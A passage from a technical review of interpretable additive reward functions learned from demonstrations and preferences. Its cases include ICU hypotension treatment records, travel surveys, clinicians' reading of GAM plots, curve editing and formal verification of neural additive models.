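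They did not include a GAM with flexible curves, but Objectworld would be a good test for one. If the four combinations of near and far were equally common, the best additive fit would give a reward of 0.5 near the second colour and −0.5 elsewhere. The first colour would have no effect, even though the true reward is lowest near that colour alone. A GA2M with a heat map for the two distances could represent the true reward exactly. Comparing the two models would show how much worse decisions become when the interaction is left out, which the sepsis experiment could not show.

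They also fitted the rewards to the paths of 26 visitors to a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. To look for interactions, they varied the distances to two exhibits, held the other features at their medians, and subtracted the best additive fit from each reward. Only the hyperbolic rewards had a nonzero remainder. This by itself is weak evidence that visitors' preferences interact, because the hyperbolic formula produces interactions regardless of the data. The neural network could have learned interactions but did not, though it was trained on only 18 paths.

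A second check is more persuasive. For each pair of exhibits, Rusu and colleagues calculated how strongly coming close to one correlated with coming close to the other. The correlation was stronger for pairs with a stronger interaction in the hyperbolic reward, even after accounting for the distance between the exhibits. However, a visitor might approach two exhibits because she likes ceramics of a certain period, and her rewards for them could then add up without any interaction.

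### Additive rewards since CAIRL

No later work seems to deliberately use a GAM, NAM or EBM as a reward learned from demonstrations or preferences, for language models or anything else. Such a reward could easily exist under another name, as the Hopper program does. The most closely related work uses part of the idea.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people about single features as well as whole options. For example, someone comparing two mushrooms also says which has the better colour. The training loss adds the errors on these questions to the errors on the overall choices, with a weight β between 0 and 1. The method assumes a linear reward, but the extra questions only require each feature to contribute separately to the reward, so they would work equally well for the curves of a GAM. They would also have the same weakness as a GAM, because a person whose preferred colour depends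 on the mushroom's shape can't give a single answer.

An additive reward would be easier to learn from preferences than from demonstrations. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the total reward. With a GAM, R(A) − R(B) is a sum of one difference per feature. Training is then ordinary classification with fixed labels, so the objection to boosted trees in adversarial training, where the imitating policy keeps changing, does not apply. Someone could fit an EBM-style reward to the 600 comparisons from one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks and compare its plots with their tree.

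Reward models for language models score a chatbot's replies so that training can favour the better ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds explicit features of the reply to such a model and measures how much each one improves its predictions of human choices. It then uses SHAP, a method that divides a single score into contributions from the features. These contributions add up like those of a GAM, but the same feature value can contribute differently in different replies, so no single curve describes a feature's effect. The paper also looks for bias by correlating each feature with the score. If people preferred replies of medium length, the correlation between length and score could be close to zero even though length mattered a great deal.

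## Rewards learned from hospital and travel records

Researchers working with real records have no true reward to compare the learned reward with, so they can only check whether a policy trained on it acts as the experts did and whether it makes sense to someone who knows the task.

### A value for every combination of ranges

*Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) presents interpretable AIRL (iAIRL), a version of AIRL, and uses it to learn a reward for treating low blood pressure from the MIMIC-III records of 16,502 patients. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had interviewed intensive-care doctors, who tended to think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, not as a point on a scale. The reward therefore divides each measurement into low, medium and high ranges and has one value for each combination of ranges across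 the measurements.

The model also learns the boundaries between ranges during training. These boundaries are soft, as in NODE-GAM, so a patient near one belongs partly to both ranges. Suppose her blood pressure counts as 70% low and 30% medium, and her urine output as 80% low and 20% medium. Multiplying these shares gives a weight of 0.56 for low pressure with low urine output, 0.14 for low pressure with medium urine output, 0.24 for medium pressure with low urine output, and 0.06 for medium pressure with medium urine output. Her reward is the sum of the values for these four combinations, each multiplied by its weight.

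N boundaries divide each feature into N + 1 ranges, so D features have (N + 1)^D combinations. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used two boundaries and five features, which gives 3⁵ = 243. With two boundaries for each of the 29 measurements in CAIRL's hospital reward, a separate value for every combination would require 3²⁹ values, about 69 trillion, while an additive reward with the same ranges needs only 59. But iAIRL can represent any interaction among its five features. These include blood pressure and urine output, so iAIRL could represent the lenient blood pressure threshold in the reward by Futoma and colleagues.

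The other three features, also chosen with clinicians, were heart rate, lactate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). A penalty on the size of the values pushed most of them towards zero and left about 73 that mattered.

Every half hour, the policy chose one of five vasopressor levels and one of five fluid levels. To simulate a treatment, the method found similar patients in the records who had received it and used what happened next to one of them. Training started from a policy that copied the doctors and matched 73.69% of their choices in held-out records. The match fell to 71.08% after training with an ordinary neural network as the reward, and to 64.43% after training with the iAIRL reward.

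The readable reward performed almost seven points worse than the neural network, which is not that small a loss, although Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez conclude that it performs only slightly worse. The cause is unclear because the neural network could use all the measurements, while iAIRL could use only five. When the iAIRL policy was wrong, it was often off by only one dose level. It did worst at high doses, perhaps because doctors decide extreme cases using information outside the five features.

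They also fitted a decision tree to the neural reward to try to show that it was too complicated to summarize. The tree had 243 leaves, and its typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. That error is strangely large, since guessing 0 every time would give an error of only 0.58 if the rewards were spread evenly over the scale.

### What an intensivist made of it

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the iAIRL reward to one practising intensivist, who thought its highest and lowest values made sense. The reward was low for low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate, and high for normal to high blood pressure with good urine output. The learned boundary for low urine output matched the level at which he would act.

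The boundary for low blood pressure was around 47 mmHg, lower than he expected. He thought it could still be reasonable, since a doctor might act at 55 to avoid 47. The goal of avoiding 47 does differ from a rule to act at 55, but this explanation also makes the reward hard to refute, because a boundary at 55 would have looked right too.

He objected to some of the middling values, where the reward penalized bad creatinine more than bad blood pressure. This made no sense to him as a treatment goal, because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. One would also expect errors here, because doctors' behaviour cannot determine the reward for something they cannot influence. The order of the middling values changed between training runs, while the extreme ones stayed much the same.

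The intensivist said the reward confirmed what he and his colleagues were aiming for. He did not see a comparison reward, such as one trained on shuffled records, so it is hard to know how easily he would have accepted a wrong one.

### Curves for 29 measurements

Chang and colleagues applied CAIRL to the same problem and database. They kept 9,404 stays of adults who had at least two treatments in their first 72 hours, and divided each stay into two-hour steps. Fluids and vasopressors each had four levels (none, low, medium and high), so the policy had 16 choices. The policy could use 73 inputs, including past doses and flags for missing measurements. The reward consisted only of a curve for each of 29 measurements.

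The table shows how often each policy matched the doctors in held-out records, in percent.

| Form of the reward | Current state | Predicted next state (CAIRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| GAM | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Neural network | 73.8 | 74.4 |

A policy that copied the doctors matched 72.0% of their actions. The results varied between test runs by 0.3 to 1.0 points, so the table gives no reason to prefer one form of reward to another. Unlike iAIRL, the GAM did no worse than a neural network, perhaps because it could use all 29 measurements.

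The curves were another matter. Chang and colleagues describe 16 of the 29 and compare them with the normal range for each measurement. These are nine of them:

| Measurement | GAM reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Drops above 2 | Rises |
| Temperature | Highest between 36 and 38 degrees | Rises |
| Urine output | Much lower below 50 | Falls |
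| Consciousness (3 is deep coma, 15 is alert) | Rises steadily | Falls |
| Potassium | Much lower above 5.1 | Rises |
| Systolic pressure | Low at low pressures, still high near 200 | Falls |
| Oxygen in the blood (PO2) | High below 80, drops just above 100 | Rises |
| Heart rate | Higher when slower, even at 20 | Falls |

Taken literally, the linear reward implies that doctors prefer their patients to be comatose, with high lactate and low urine output. Chang and colleagues report that its slope had the wrong sign for ten of the 16 measurements. They think this happens because a straight line cannot fit the data, so the model compensates by changing the signs of correlated features.

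### Matching the doctors' actions

This absurd reward produced a policy that matched the doctors' decisions as well as any other. Matching is therefore a weak test of a reward, as expected when many rewards fit the same behaviour.

The 75% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often doctors did nothing. In the hourly data of Futoma and colleagues, a program that never treated anyone would match the doctors about 85% of the time. That rate must be lower for two-hour steps and for patients who all had at least two treatments, but doing nothing could still account for most of the 75%.

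Chang and colleagues found that the linear policy prescribed fluids but not vasopressors, the other treatment under study. The GAM policy used both, which is closer to what doctors do, but it treated more often and with higher doses than doctors did. Its most common choices included medium doses of vasopressors and high doses of fluids.

They suggest that the transition model may predict a noticeable change in the patient only at higher doses. The reward could also contribute, since it has no curve for dose and its systolic pressure curve does not fall when pressure gets too high. Adding a penalty for each dose would be an easy way to test this.

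Chang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the penalty for departing from the cloned policy, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%, where choosing at random among 16 treatments would give about 6%. Much of the 74.7% must therefore come from staying close to the cloned policy, since the learned reward and predicted outcomes were not enough to lead a policy to the doctors' choices. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that stopping training at a good moment can have the same effect as the penalty. One could test the finished reward by training a new policy on it without cloning.

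Removing the shaping term lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The term is there to correct the curves, not the actions, so comparing the curves with and without it would have been a better test of its usefulness.

CAIRL consistently beat plain copying when there were few patients to learn from. This is a good reason to use it for imitation, but not evidence that the curves are right.

### High reward at a systolic pressure of 200

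Three of the GAM's curves have high rewards at values no doctor would want in a patient: a systolic pressure near 200, a PO2 below 80 and a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues attribute the high reward for systolic pressure to the flatness of NODE-GAM's tree-like curves. They call the one for low PO2 "likely another artifact" without giving a cause.

Flatness can explain the shape of the systolic curve near 200 only if the data don't determine the curve there. These patients were treated for low blood pressure, so few of them can have had pressures that high. Sparse data can also leave curves that aren't built from trees undetermined. *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (2023) fits additive curves, built from splines or waves, to the long-run value of actions and applies them to recovery from surgery. In its simulations, the curves generally had the right shape where data were not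 sparse.

The heart rate curve also suggests that trees are not the only cause of the fault. The linear reward has a worse version of it, because its line is highest at the slowest heart rate. Both models learned from patients whose hearts beat too fast that slower is better, and both applied this to a rate at which a patient is close to death.

The classifier can correct such errors only if the imitating policy produces extreme values during training. The cloning penalty may have prevented this, because a policy kept close to the doctors' choices would rarely have pushed a patient's pressure towards 200.

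The quantile transform flattens any curve beyond the range of the data. It can also make a curve look flat within that range, because it squeezes long tails together. If 0.5% of readings are above 180 mmHg and 0.1% are above 200, the two pressures are at 2.58 and 3.09 on the new scale. The 20 mmHg gap between them becomes 0.51 units, less than the 0.84 units between the median and the 80th percentile. A curve that changes gently on the new scale would look nearly flat when plotted against the original pressures.

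The curves for the three pressures in the reward could also offset each other. A patient with a blood pressure of 200/100 has a MAP of about 133, and the MAP curve falls after 100, so her total reward may be lower than that of a patient at 120/80 even though the systolic curve is high. Chang and colleagues use correlated features to explain the linear reward's wrong slopes, and the same explanation could also apply to the GAM's.

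Low oxygen needs a different explanation, because a PO2 below 80 is not rare in intensive care. A patient breathing ordinary air often has a lower PO2 than one on a ventilator with extra oxygen, and is usually less sick, so the curve might reflect how sick the patients were. Fluids and vasopressors also don't treat low oxygen, so the doctors' choices contain little information about the oxygen level they want.

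These explanations are compatible, and the published results are not enough to tell them apart. The comparison's only other rewards were linear functions and neural networks. Nobody has trained CAIRL with splines or a NAM on the same patients, or dropped two of the three pressures, so it remains a reasonable guess that trees caused the artifact.

### What agreement with guidelines can prove

The best evidence for the GAM's curves concerns MAP and lactate, which fluids and vasopressors are meant to improve. Futoma and colleagues had worked with a physician to design rewards for both well before CAIRL existed. The learned curves change near the same values as the designed rewards, 65 for MAP and 2 for lactate. The agreement is weaker for MAP, because the designed reward rises below 65 and reaches its maximum by that value, while the learned one is described as rising above 65.

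For several other measurements, agreement is harder to interpret. The GAM's reward drops sharply when INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, exceeds 1.1 and when ALT, an enzyme that leaks from a damaged liver, exceeds 50. It also has a threshold at 1.2 for bilirubin. All three values are close to the limits of the normal range. But vasopressors and fluids can hardly change liver function or clotting within two hours, so a doctor's choice between them provides almost no evidence about her goals for these measurements.

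The thresholds must come from somewhere else. The classifier compares recorded measurements with predicted ones, and predictions tend to be smoother than real data. If real INR values cluster just below 1.1 and predicted ones are more spread out, the classifier would reward values below 1.1 regardless of the doctors' goals. This is speculation, but one could check it by giving the classifier recorded and predicted outcomes of the same treatments. Any resulting curve would reflect prediction errors, not the doctors' goals.

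The normal ranges also need checking. Chang and colleagues took most of them from general health websites, including Healthline, WebMD and Wikipedia. Their potassium range starts at 2.5, which doctors consider dangerously low. The normal range starts at about 3.5.

The normal range for urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is 2.1 to 8.5 millimoles per litre. MIMIC-III records urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, and in those units the range is about 6 to 24. The GAM's reward drops sharply around 8, which Chang and colleagues count as agreement with the guideline. Unless they converted the units, the drop is within the normal range, far below its upper limit, and does not match the guideline.

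Their choices during development may also have favoured agreement. They preferred the quantile transform to the log transform of Futoma and colleagues because it gave "more meaningful results". If they judged this from the curves, the curves look sensible partly because they chose the transform that made them look that way.

A more basic problem is that Chang and colleagues take agreement with the guideline as a sign that CAIRL has recovered the doctors' goal, and usually call disagreement an artifact. This is sensible for a pressure of 200. But doctors sometimes depart from guidelines for good reasons, and researchers who dismiss every departure will miss those cases. Comparing a curve with the guideline can expose a bad reward, as it did for the linear one, but it can't show that a plausible curve describes what these doctors wanted.

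### When the records leave out the reason for treatment

CAIRL's curves depend on its predictions being right, for which Chang and colleagues list three assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is what the recorded treatment leads to (consistency).
- Every treatment has some chance of being chosen in every situation (overlap).
- The records contain everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome (no hidden confounders).

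The last one is the most doubtful. Suppose two patients have identical measurements, but one looks grey and clammy, which nobody records. Her blood pressure would fall by 10 mmHg without treatment. The doctor gives her a vasopressor that raises it by 8, so the records show a fall of 2. The other patient looks well, gets no vasopressor, and her blood pressure stays the same.

From many such pairs, the transition model would learn that the drug lowers pressure by 2. A doctor who keeps giving it then appears to want a lower pressure, so the reward slopes the wrong way. If the drug raised pressure by 15, the records would show a rise of only 5. A policy using this model would need higher doses than the doctors to reach the same predicted pressure, which is what Chang and colleagues observed. The GAM and linear rewards both used this kind of transition model, so hidden confounding alone cannot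 explain why their slopes differ.

The records may also have too little overlap between patients who receive different treatments. If doctors almost never give a high dose of vasopressor to patients with normal blood pressure, the model has almost no examples of what would happen. The weights that correct for severity make this worse. If a treatment is used in 5% of all steps but a particular patient had only a 0.1% chance of receiving it, the record of that treatment gets a weight of 50 and counts as much as 50 records with a weight of 1.

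### Measuring how much is missing

Missing information can distort a reward even if the predictions are perfect. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors always choose treatment A when blood pressure is low, as it is in a quarter of cases, and treatment B when it is high. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL makes B look better and a quarter of the choices look like mistakes. In the maximum entropy model with a temperature of 1, the reward for B would be higher by log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient, including the quarter with low blood pressure, for whom A should have the higher reward.

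Their method asks how much the reward would have to change from patient to patient for all the choices to look right. It first learns an ordinary neural reward r̄ from the recorded measurements x and the action a, and then keeps r̄ fixed. For each patient n, it adds an adjustment:

r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}.

The points μ_k are typical patient states, and κ is close to 1 when x is near μ_k and close to 0 when x is far from it. The number z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the appeal of action a to patient n's doctor when x is near μ_k. Training penalizes the sizes of these numbers, so it uses them only where the shared reward fails to explain the doctor's choices. Their total size, averaged over patients, measures how much information may be missing.

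Benac and colleagues tested this on problems where they had hidden the information themselves. The average size was 1.2 in a navigation task where one hidden fact determined whether to go left or right, and 2.7 when two independent facts each determined a turn. In a cancer simulator, the average size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's state.

They then applied it to low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database, where the four possible actions were giving nothing, a vasopressor, fluids or both.

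| Information available | Ordinary IRL, actions matched | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Including the recorded measurements more than halves the necessary adjustment, so they contain much of what doctors respond to. Adding measurements that predict little hardly changes the adjustment. Even with everything in the records, ordinary IRL failed to match more than a third of the doctors' choices.

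The rise to 89% is less impressive because the method is tested on the same choices used to fit each patient's adjustments. With large enough adjustments, it could match nearly any choices. Benac and colleagues also assume that doctors act almost optimally, so the method cannot distinguish between missing information, a disagreement between two doctors and an ordinary mistake, and the 5.63 includes all three.

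The method could be useful for additive rewards. If the shared reward were a GAM, the adjustments would also have to make up for interactions that the GAM cannot represent. Comparing the size of the adjustments under a GAM and under a neural reward would give a rough idea of how much of the doctors' behaviour is left unexplained because the GAM is restricted to separate curves.

Other researchers have looked for doctors' goals in sources other than their treatment decisions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns from comparisons between patients' trajectories, drawn from clinical narratives. Learning from comparisons does not require the recorded treatments to have been good, but narratives, like tables of measurements, can omit information.

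### Interpreting a neural reward after training

The alternative to a readable reward is to train an unrestricted one and interpret it afterwards. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a Singapore travel survey in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*. After cleaning, the data covered one day for each of 21,936 people, divided into 96 steps of 15 minutes. At each step, a person was at home, at work, at school, somewhere else or travelling.

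The travel study used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) with neural networks. The reward depended on the current activity, its duration so far, the time of day, the next activity, and personal characteristics such as age, gender, income and employment. Given only a person's characteristics, the trained policy generated a whole day and matched the recorded activity in 80.4% of time steps, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained to copy recorded choices and 74.9% for a standard linear choice model. Generating a whole day is a stricter test than those in the hospital studies, because an early mistake can cause more mistakes later in the day.

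A network with so many inputs has no curves to plot. Liang and colleagues instead calculated the reward at each step of people's actual days and looked for patterns:

- The reward was usually lowest at the moment someone left an activity to travel.
- It tended to rise during an activity and then fall after a certain time.
- The average was higher for home, work and school than for other activities, and lowest for travel.
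- Grouping people by their sequence of rewards gave four clusters, dominated by students, full-time employees, a mixture of the two, and homemakers and retired people.

They conclude that people dislike travelling and have a preferred duration for each activity. Both conclusions are plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the reward only restated how likely each choice is. Because the reward can depend on the action, this empty explanation, log π(a|s), can't be ruled out. Suppose someone at work has a 95% chance of staying for another 15 minutes. The reward for staying would be log 0.95 = −0.05, and the reward for leaving would be log 0.05 = −3.00. Once she is travelling, she might be equally likely to arrive or to keep travelling, and each would have a reward of −0.69. Leaving work would therefore have the lowest reward of the day, even if she loved travelling.

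Liang and colleagues also added up each person's rewards over the day and compared the totals between groups. Students had the highest totals and homemakers the lowest. Women made up 20% of the top quarter but more than 70% of the bottom quarter. The researchers suggest that duties at home may generate less "socially recognized value".

The data cannot support this comparison. Adding the same amount to every woman's reward changes no predictions, as with a patient's age in the hospital records. The totals could also measure how predictable a day is. If the reward is log π, its undiscounted sum over a day is the logarithm of that day's probability, which is higher for a student with a fixed timetable than for a homemaker whose errands vary. Liang and colleagues did find that regular days had the highest totals. They acknowledge that how these values relate to people's perceptions is largely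 unexplored.

A GAM would have made these problems easier to notice but would not have solved them, since it could also include a curve for gender or a separate value for each action. Its plot would show one bar for women and another for men, so a reader could ask what the difference means, whereas the neural reward spreads that difference through the daily totals. But a GAM would need a pair term for duration and activity to capture how the effect of duration depends on the activity, since the best length of stay is longer at work than at a shop.

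## Whether people and software can check the plots

A plot is useful only if people read it correctly and notice when something is wrong. Supporters of additive models tend to assume people will do both. In *NeurCAM*, Upadhya and Cohen (2024) argue that people can simulate a GAM by looking up a value on each graph and adding the results, so decision makers in healthcare can understand it easily.

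For a reward function, that sum is only the reward for one state. A doctor deciding whether a program should maximize the reward has more to check:

- whether each curve rises and falls in the right places
- whether its thresholds are at sensible values
- what it does at values that few patients reach
- how large its changes are compared with those of the other curves
- which treatments a program chooses when it maximizes the sum

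A reader can check the direction, thresholds and tails of each curve one plot at a time, but has to compare plots to judge the relative size of effects. No plot shows which treatments will be chosen, because that also depends on what each drug does. Nearly all the research on how people read these plots concerns single plots from prediction models.

### Twelve doctors and eight plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA2M on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. They picked four curves and four heat maps from its 68 plots, so that half of the eight followed medical knowledge and half contradicted it. Twelve doctors from an anaesthesiology and intensive care department in Münster watched a ten-minute video about such models and then answered questions about each plot.

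The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. When judging whether statements about the shapes were true, such as that the risk was lowest at a respiratory rate of around 20, they were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so doctors who knew the answer two-thirds of the time and guessed otherwise would score about 83%. The median rating that doctors in the study gave their own understanding was "certain". Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these models but warn that doctors may overestimate how well they do so.

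An 83% success rate still leads to several errors when a reward has many plots. If a doctor had an 83% chance of correctly reading one important property of each of the 29 curves in the CAIRL hospital reward, she would misread about five of them.

The doctors also said whether they would include each plot in the final model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though half of the plots contradicted medical knowledge. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question was open to interpretation. They think some doctors included most plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched their knowledge. Including most plots is reasonable for a risk score, which a doctor can ignore, but much less reasonable for a reward, because a program that maximizes the reward acts on every curve.

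The doctors' comments are also relevant to the choice between trees and smoother curves. In seven comments, doctors complained that the risk fluctuated with small changes in a measurement, and in five, that it behaved strangely at very high or low values. The software had divided each feature into as many as 256 ranges, so jagged curves were to be expected. For simplicity, the researchers had left out the bars showing how many patients had each value, so the doctors could not see which of the strange tails were based on little data.

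The team found that it had to interpret some plots as a group, because the model had one curve for the total score on a coma scale and others for the scores that make up the total. This is an example of concurvity.

### Finding planted faults

People can read a curve correctly and still miss a fault in it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in American census data and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six data scientists then explored a tree-based GAM through its plots, and five explored an unrestricted model through SHAP plots. The counts below cover all eleven.

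| Planted fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employment listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at age 38, much like the drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 in the intensive-care records. Most participants missed the fault even though one question was directly about age and income.

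Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Respondents also leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious or seeing manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced respondents did this less.

In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners the same questions about a dataset and a model. One group had no special tools, one had GAM plots, one had SHAP plots, and two had interactive dashboards. Those with static plots took a fifth as long as the group without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The dashboards took more effort to use and didn't help either. The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they find a plausible answer, which is easier with a plot. Participants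 who were more sceptical and less confident tended to be more accurate.

This result is evidence against giving a doctor a set of plots and treating her approval as a safety check. She would probably do better with specific questions, such as what the curve does above 150 mmHg and whether that is acceptable. I would not conclude that doctors are better off without plots, because the 17% combines GAM and SHAP plots, and the group without tools could still explore the data with code, which a doctor approving a reward usually could not do.

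Most of the more recent experiments with GAM plots have not measured whether people notice a faulty curve. For example, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested whether seeing a GAM's curves changes how people use its predictions, in a task where participants predicted bike rentals. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), participants played managers of a bike-sharing company, wrote down five insights from a GAM, and rated how helpful it was.

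### Curves instead of heat maps

The choice of plot also matters if a doctor's goals involve interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heat maps with several curves per feature, each for a different group of cases. For bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. This model closed 83% of the accuracy gap between a GAM and a GA2M. A reader would need a curve and seven heat maps to work out the effect of the hour from the GA2M.

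In a test, 25 people used both kinds of plot and answered more accurately with the separate curves than with heat maps. The doctors in Münster did about as well with heat maps as with ordinary curves, but their heat maps and curves showed different features, so that comparison is weak evidence about the best way to draw a given interaction.

The blood pressure reward of Futoma and colleagues is more lenient when urine output is adequate, so separate curves would suit it. A doctor would see one pressure curve for adequate urine output and one for low output, and could check each threshold directly.

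However, such plots can hide a jump in the reward. Suppose a patient's pressure is slightly below 65 and her urine output falls from adequate to low. Her reward drops because the stricter pressure curve now applies, but the drop doesn't appear on the curve for urine output. The 2026 model's plots mark such jumps with a dotted line and an arrow showing their direction. A reader who ignores the line would underestimate how much the reward depends on urine output.

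### Plausible curves with a bad sum

Suppose a doctor reads all 29 curves correctly and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The reward can still make a bad trade-off.

Suppose a patient has already had plenty of fluid. Another litre would collect in her lungs and lower her oxygen, which would subtract 0.6 from the reward. It would also dilute her blood and slightly improve many laboratory values. If 20 curves gain 0.04 each and the other eight don't change, the total change is 20 × 0.04 − 0.6 = +0.2, so a program that looks one step ahead gives the fluid.

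These numbers are invented, but plausible curves could produce them. The oxygen curve falls when oxygen falls, and the laboratory curves rise as the values improve. A gain of 0.04 is 2% of the height of a plot whose vertical axis runs from −1 to 1, so the doctor would hardly see it. She approved 29 shapes, but nobody asked her whether 20 tiny improvements should outweigh one serious deterioration.

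Relative size is also where CAIRL probably went wrong in the sepsis simulation, even though its four curves had the right shapes.

Comparisons between patients are a better way to check this. In the simulator's true reward, for example, low blood pressure lowers the reward by 1.2 and a high heart rate lowers it by 1.0. A patient with normal pressure and a high heart rate therefore gets a higher reward than one with low pressure and a normal heart rate. A doctor can say whether she agrees with that ranking. With 29 curves, 28 such questions would compare blood pressure with each of the others.

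The doctor might miss the problem with the fluid even after asking these questions, because each of the 20 gains looks too small to matter. To find it, the doctor would have to compare whole patients before and after the extra litre, or look at the treatments the program chooses. Looking at the treatments is the more direct check because it also exposes mistakes in the model that predicts their effects.

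### Editing a curve

When a doctor finds a fault, an additive model makes it easy to change one curve and leave the others alone. GAM Changer, an editor for EBMs that Zijie Wang and colleagues released in 2021, lets a user drag part of a curve, smooth it, or force it to rise or fall steadily. In a prediction model, lowering a curve by 0.3 between two values lowers the total before the link function by 0.3 for cases in that range and leaves it the same for all other cases.

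Editing the reward changes treatment only after someone solves for the policy again, and the new policy can differ for patients far from the edited range. In the earlier example, the doctor's reward jumps from 0 to 1 at 65 mmHg, the drug raises pressure by about 10 mmHg, and each dose subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A colleague who thinks 60 mmHg is good enough might move the jump to 60.

| Expected pressure without a dose | Gain from the dose, jump at 65 | Gain, jump at 60 |
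|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 70 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The edit changes the curve only between 60 and 65, but a program that plans one hour ahead now starts treating the patient at 45 and stops treating the patient at 70. The colleague probably wanted it to stop treating the patient at 70, but the treatment at 45 is a surprise that she could not have foreseen from the edited plot.

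Correlated features also make the curves harder to edit. A doctor would want to lower CAIRL's systolic pressure curve near 200, but the mean arterial pressure (MAP) curve may already compensate for that error. If she lowers the systolic curve too, the reward penalizes the same danger twice, and a program might lower high pressures too aggressively. She should compare the total reward for a few typical patients before and after the edit.

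Another useful check is whether the edited reward still explains the recorded decisions. If it explains them clearly worse, the reward now describes the editor's goals rather than those of the doctors in the records, though the edit may still be an improvement.

### What software can prove

Some checks don't need a person to look at the curves. For example, software can find the state with the highest additive reward by taking the highest point of every curve. For CAIRL's hospital reward, that state would be a patient with a heart rate of about 20, which is enough to show that something is wrong. This check can also raise false alarms, because the combination of peaks may be physically impossible.

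Other questions concern one patient, such as which measurements are enough to keep the reward above −1.9, whatever happens to the others. In the sepsis simulator, a patient whose four measurements are all at their best levels has a reward of 0. At worst, blood pressure can subtract 1.2, heart rate 1.0, oxygen 1.0 and glucose 0.8. No single measurement is enough, but blood pressure and oxygen together are, because the reward can't fall below −1.8 if both stay normal.

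In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is that fast in every case.

| Question | Any GAM, few possible values per feature | Splines, continuous features | NAMs and EBMs, continuous features |
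|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the answer | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest features that could change the answer | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a number | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a yes-or-no answer | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A reward is a number, so its Shapley values (the contributions that SHAP reports) are the heights of the centred curves. For a NAM, it is hard to average a network exactly over all possible inputs, but people normally average over the recorded patients, which is easy.

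The first two questions depend on finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. This is quick for a spline but can be very slow for a neural network, whose curve may have enormously many bends. The result for EBMs is more puzzling, because these questions should not be hard for an ordinary EBM. Each of its trees compares one feature with fixed thresholds, so the curve can change only at those thresholds, and a program can find the extremes exactly by evaluating the curve once in each gap. Bassan and colleagues themselves recommend dividing features into ranges to make hard questions easy.

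For NAMs, a follow-up paper has a practical method. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a neural network for every input in a range. The method has two steps:

1. For each curve, narrow down how far it could push the total towards a different answer if the feature varied within a chosen range around the patient's value. Stop once the features can be ranked.
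2. Search the ranking for the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer when the others vary.

The ranking makes this fast. Earlier methods drop features one at a time in some fixed order, which can give a larger set than necessary. In the sepsis example, a method that first lets blood pressure vary uses 1.2 of the permitted 1.9. That leaves too little for any of the other three measurements to vary, so the method returns three measurements instead of two.

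On data about loan applicants, the new method and a more careful ordering both needed 3.8 features on average, compared with 12.4 for a simple ordering. The new method took 133 seconds per explanation, and the others took more than 400. On a second credit dataset, it found much smaller sets of features but was slower than the simple ordering, taking 318 seconds compared with 146.

The researchers also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which is closer to how people usually plot a NAM. This took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations on the two credit datasets were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow peak or dip, both in this check and in a plot.

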